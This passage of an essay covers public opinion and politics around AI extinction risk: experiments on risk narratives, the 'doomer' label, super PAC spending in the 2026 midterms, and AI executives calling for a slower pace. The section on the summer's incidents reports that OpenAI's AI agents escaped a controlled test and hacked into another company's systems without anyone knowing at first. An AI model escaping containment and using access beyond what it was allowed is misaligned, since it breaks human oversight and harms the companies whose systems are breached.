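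*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which already worried them more. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems.

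On social media she summed up the result by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, welcomed the finding but called her phrase "beyond obnoxious". Her wording suggests that some academics still felt free to mock the idea of extinction, even when their own data helped those warning about it. The experiments are strong evidence about readers' immediate reactions, but weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, where one subject can easily push another off the agenda.

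The evidence about which warnings persuade people is much weaker. Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, asked 100 Americans to read one of four short texts and then say how it had changed their views. Twenty were his friends and relatives, and he paid the other 80 through a research website. After about three minutes' reading, 79 per cent said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, and about 80 per cent said they were more supportive of federal regulation. A story about people gradually losing control was the most persuasive and an explanation of how AI might misinterpret its goals was the least, but the differences could easily have been due to chance.

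The study had no control group, and participants could guess what answer Wilson hoped for. He also reported an effect size of 0.228 (Cohen's *f*) as proof that the texts had a moderate impact on concern. That figure measures how much the four texts differed from one another, so it would have been zero if all four had been equally persuasive. The study gives little reason to think that a short text changes anyone's mind for long.

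Neither study tested how people react to a warning from a politician they dislike, which is what those who feared politicization were worried about. Nor did either test how radical campaigners affect support for moderate ones, which social psychologists have studied in other movements as the "radical flank" effect. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg reported in 2022 that people supported moderate climate and animal-rights groups more after reading about a radical group in the same movement, because the moderates seemed more reasonable by comparison. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but radical demands did not. In earlier experiments, Feinberg, Willer and a colleague had found that extreme protests reduce support for the movement that uses them.

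If these results carry over to AI, Yudkowsky's demand for a worldwide halt would not by itself make milder campaigners look more reasonable. An attack like the one on Altman's home might, but it would also discredit the movement as a whole. Support for slowing AI was still high five months after that attack, so campaigners don't seem to have lost much public sympathy because of it. But most people polled may not have connected the attack with them, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on AI campaigners.

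### "Doomers" and unlikely allies

Ridicule lasted longer among investors and officials. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen compared concern about AI risk to a cult. After OpenAI's board briefly fired Sam Altman that November, another investor, Vinod Khosla, blamed the directors' faith in effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. Many people who worked on AI risk or funded that work belonged to the movement. Its reputation had already suffered in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's biggest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Using his fraud to discredit the warnings was guilt by association, because it had no bearing on whether AGI is dangerous.

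"Doomer" became the usual insult for people who expected AI to end in catastrophe, and sometimes for anyone who wanted it regulated. In October 2025 David Sacks of the White House accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to get rules that suited it. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". These critics mostly had investments in AI or a political interest in its growth. Campaigners in the 2000s would have met few such opponents.

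The attacks did not drive away the whole American right. In summer 2025, 99 senators voted down a moratorium that would have limited the states' power to regulate AI (Tech Brew (2025)). That October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who had advised Obama and Biden, as well as the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In September 2026 Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders were both asking for federal action. Support from famous people doesn't show how their followers think, but a Republican who hears the same warning from Bannon has less reason to consider it a Democratic cause.

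### Money in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 congressional elections were the first in which opposing groups spent heavily to influence AI regulation. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wanted light federal rules, relied on money from Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wanted stricter regulation and got half its money from Anthropic. The amounts raised come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and the rest from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

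| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 | 10 |

The count dates from the week of the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of the candidates it supported in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

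In June, Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, and he lost. Bores blamed AI "oligarchs", and the result might well frighten other legislators. But Public First had spent $15 million supporting him, so a lack of money can't explain his defeat. Two others who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in the House with Public First's help.

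Money did not reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the winning candidate for governor of Florida, who then supported state AI regulation that its donors opposed. In South Carolina, the group's Republican arm and a committee closely linked to the group spent $4.8 million backing the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points (UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). By then the industry had become cautious. The two biggest AI networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

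In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision. However, much of the anger was about data centres, which can raise electricity bills and disturb people living nearby. Forty-three cities voted to restrict them. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to building one locally rose in four months from 49 to 61 per cent among all adults, and from 39 to 54 per cent among Republicans. Democrats also did well across the country for reasons unrelated to AI. The elections are therefore poor evidence of what voters think about the risk of extinction from AI.

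*Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes Democrats around the country campaigning against the AI industry and its billionaires. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia attacked "tech titans" who build bunkers and warn that their own AI risks human extinction. He used the warning to argue against rich donors, who had given most of their money to Republicans. This may win votes for Democrats, but it also gives Republicans a reason to hear the warning as an attack on their side.

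Public First had tried to prevent such a split by backing candidates of both parties, including Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who had introduced a bill on AI and nuclear risks. But several of the Republicans it backed lost, while it did better with Democrats. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A law on AI would therefore almost certainly need Republican support, and Trump could still veto it.

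### Employees, executives and the summer's incidents

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he asked for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman publicly agreed that the frontier needed pacing.

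Over the summer, between the two texts, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems without either company knowing at first. In September a researcher publicly quit Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, then put the chance of this happening within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

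Amodei knew before the incident that AI could be dangerous. He had debated strategy with Yudkowsky in 2013 and signed the extinction statement in 2023, yet in October 2024 he was still urging democracies to develop AI quickly. Warnings alone had evidently not persuaded him to ask for a slower pace. The incident is a more likely trigger, but so is AI progress, since he wrote in the essay that AI was beginning to speed up its own development across the industry. He also had a commercial interest in a slowdown, because one agreed among the leading companies could protect their lead.

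The employees' letter is harder to attribute to the incident, because it appeared in the same month and a letter with so many signatures usually takes time to organise. Employees had also objected to Leading the Future's campaign against Bores, which ended in June, before the hack. In September, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million under heavy pressure from OpenAI's staff. So at least some people inside the companies cared about regulation before the hack. Years of warnings may have affected how they understood it. An engineer who had never heard that an AI might escape human control could have treated the hack as an ordinary security failure.

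The executives' appeals reached a large audience. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended eight days after Amodei's essay, 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Thirty-nine per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 per cent in August, but the rise was small enough to be due to chance.
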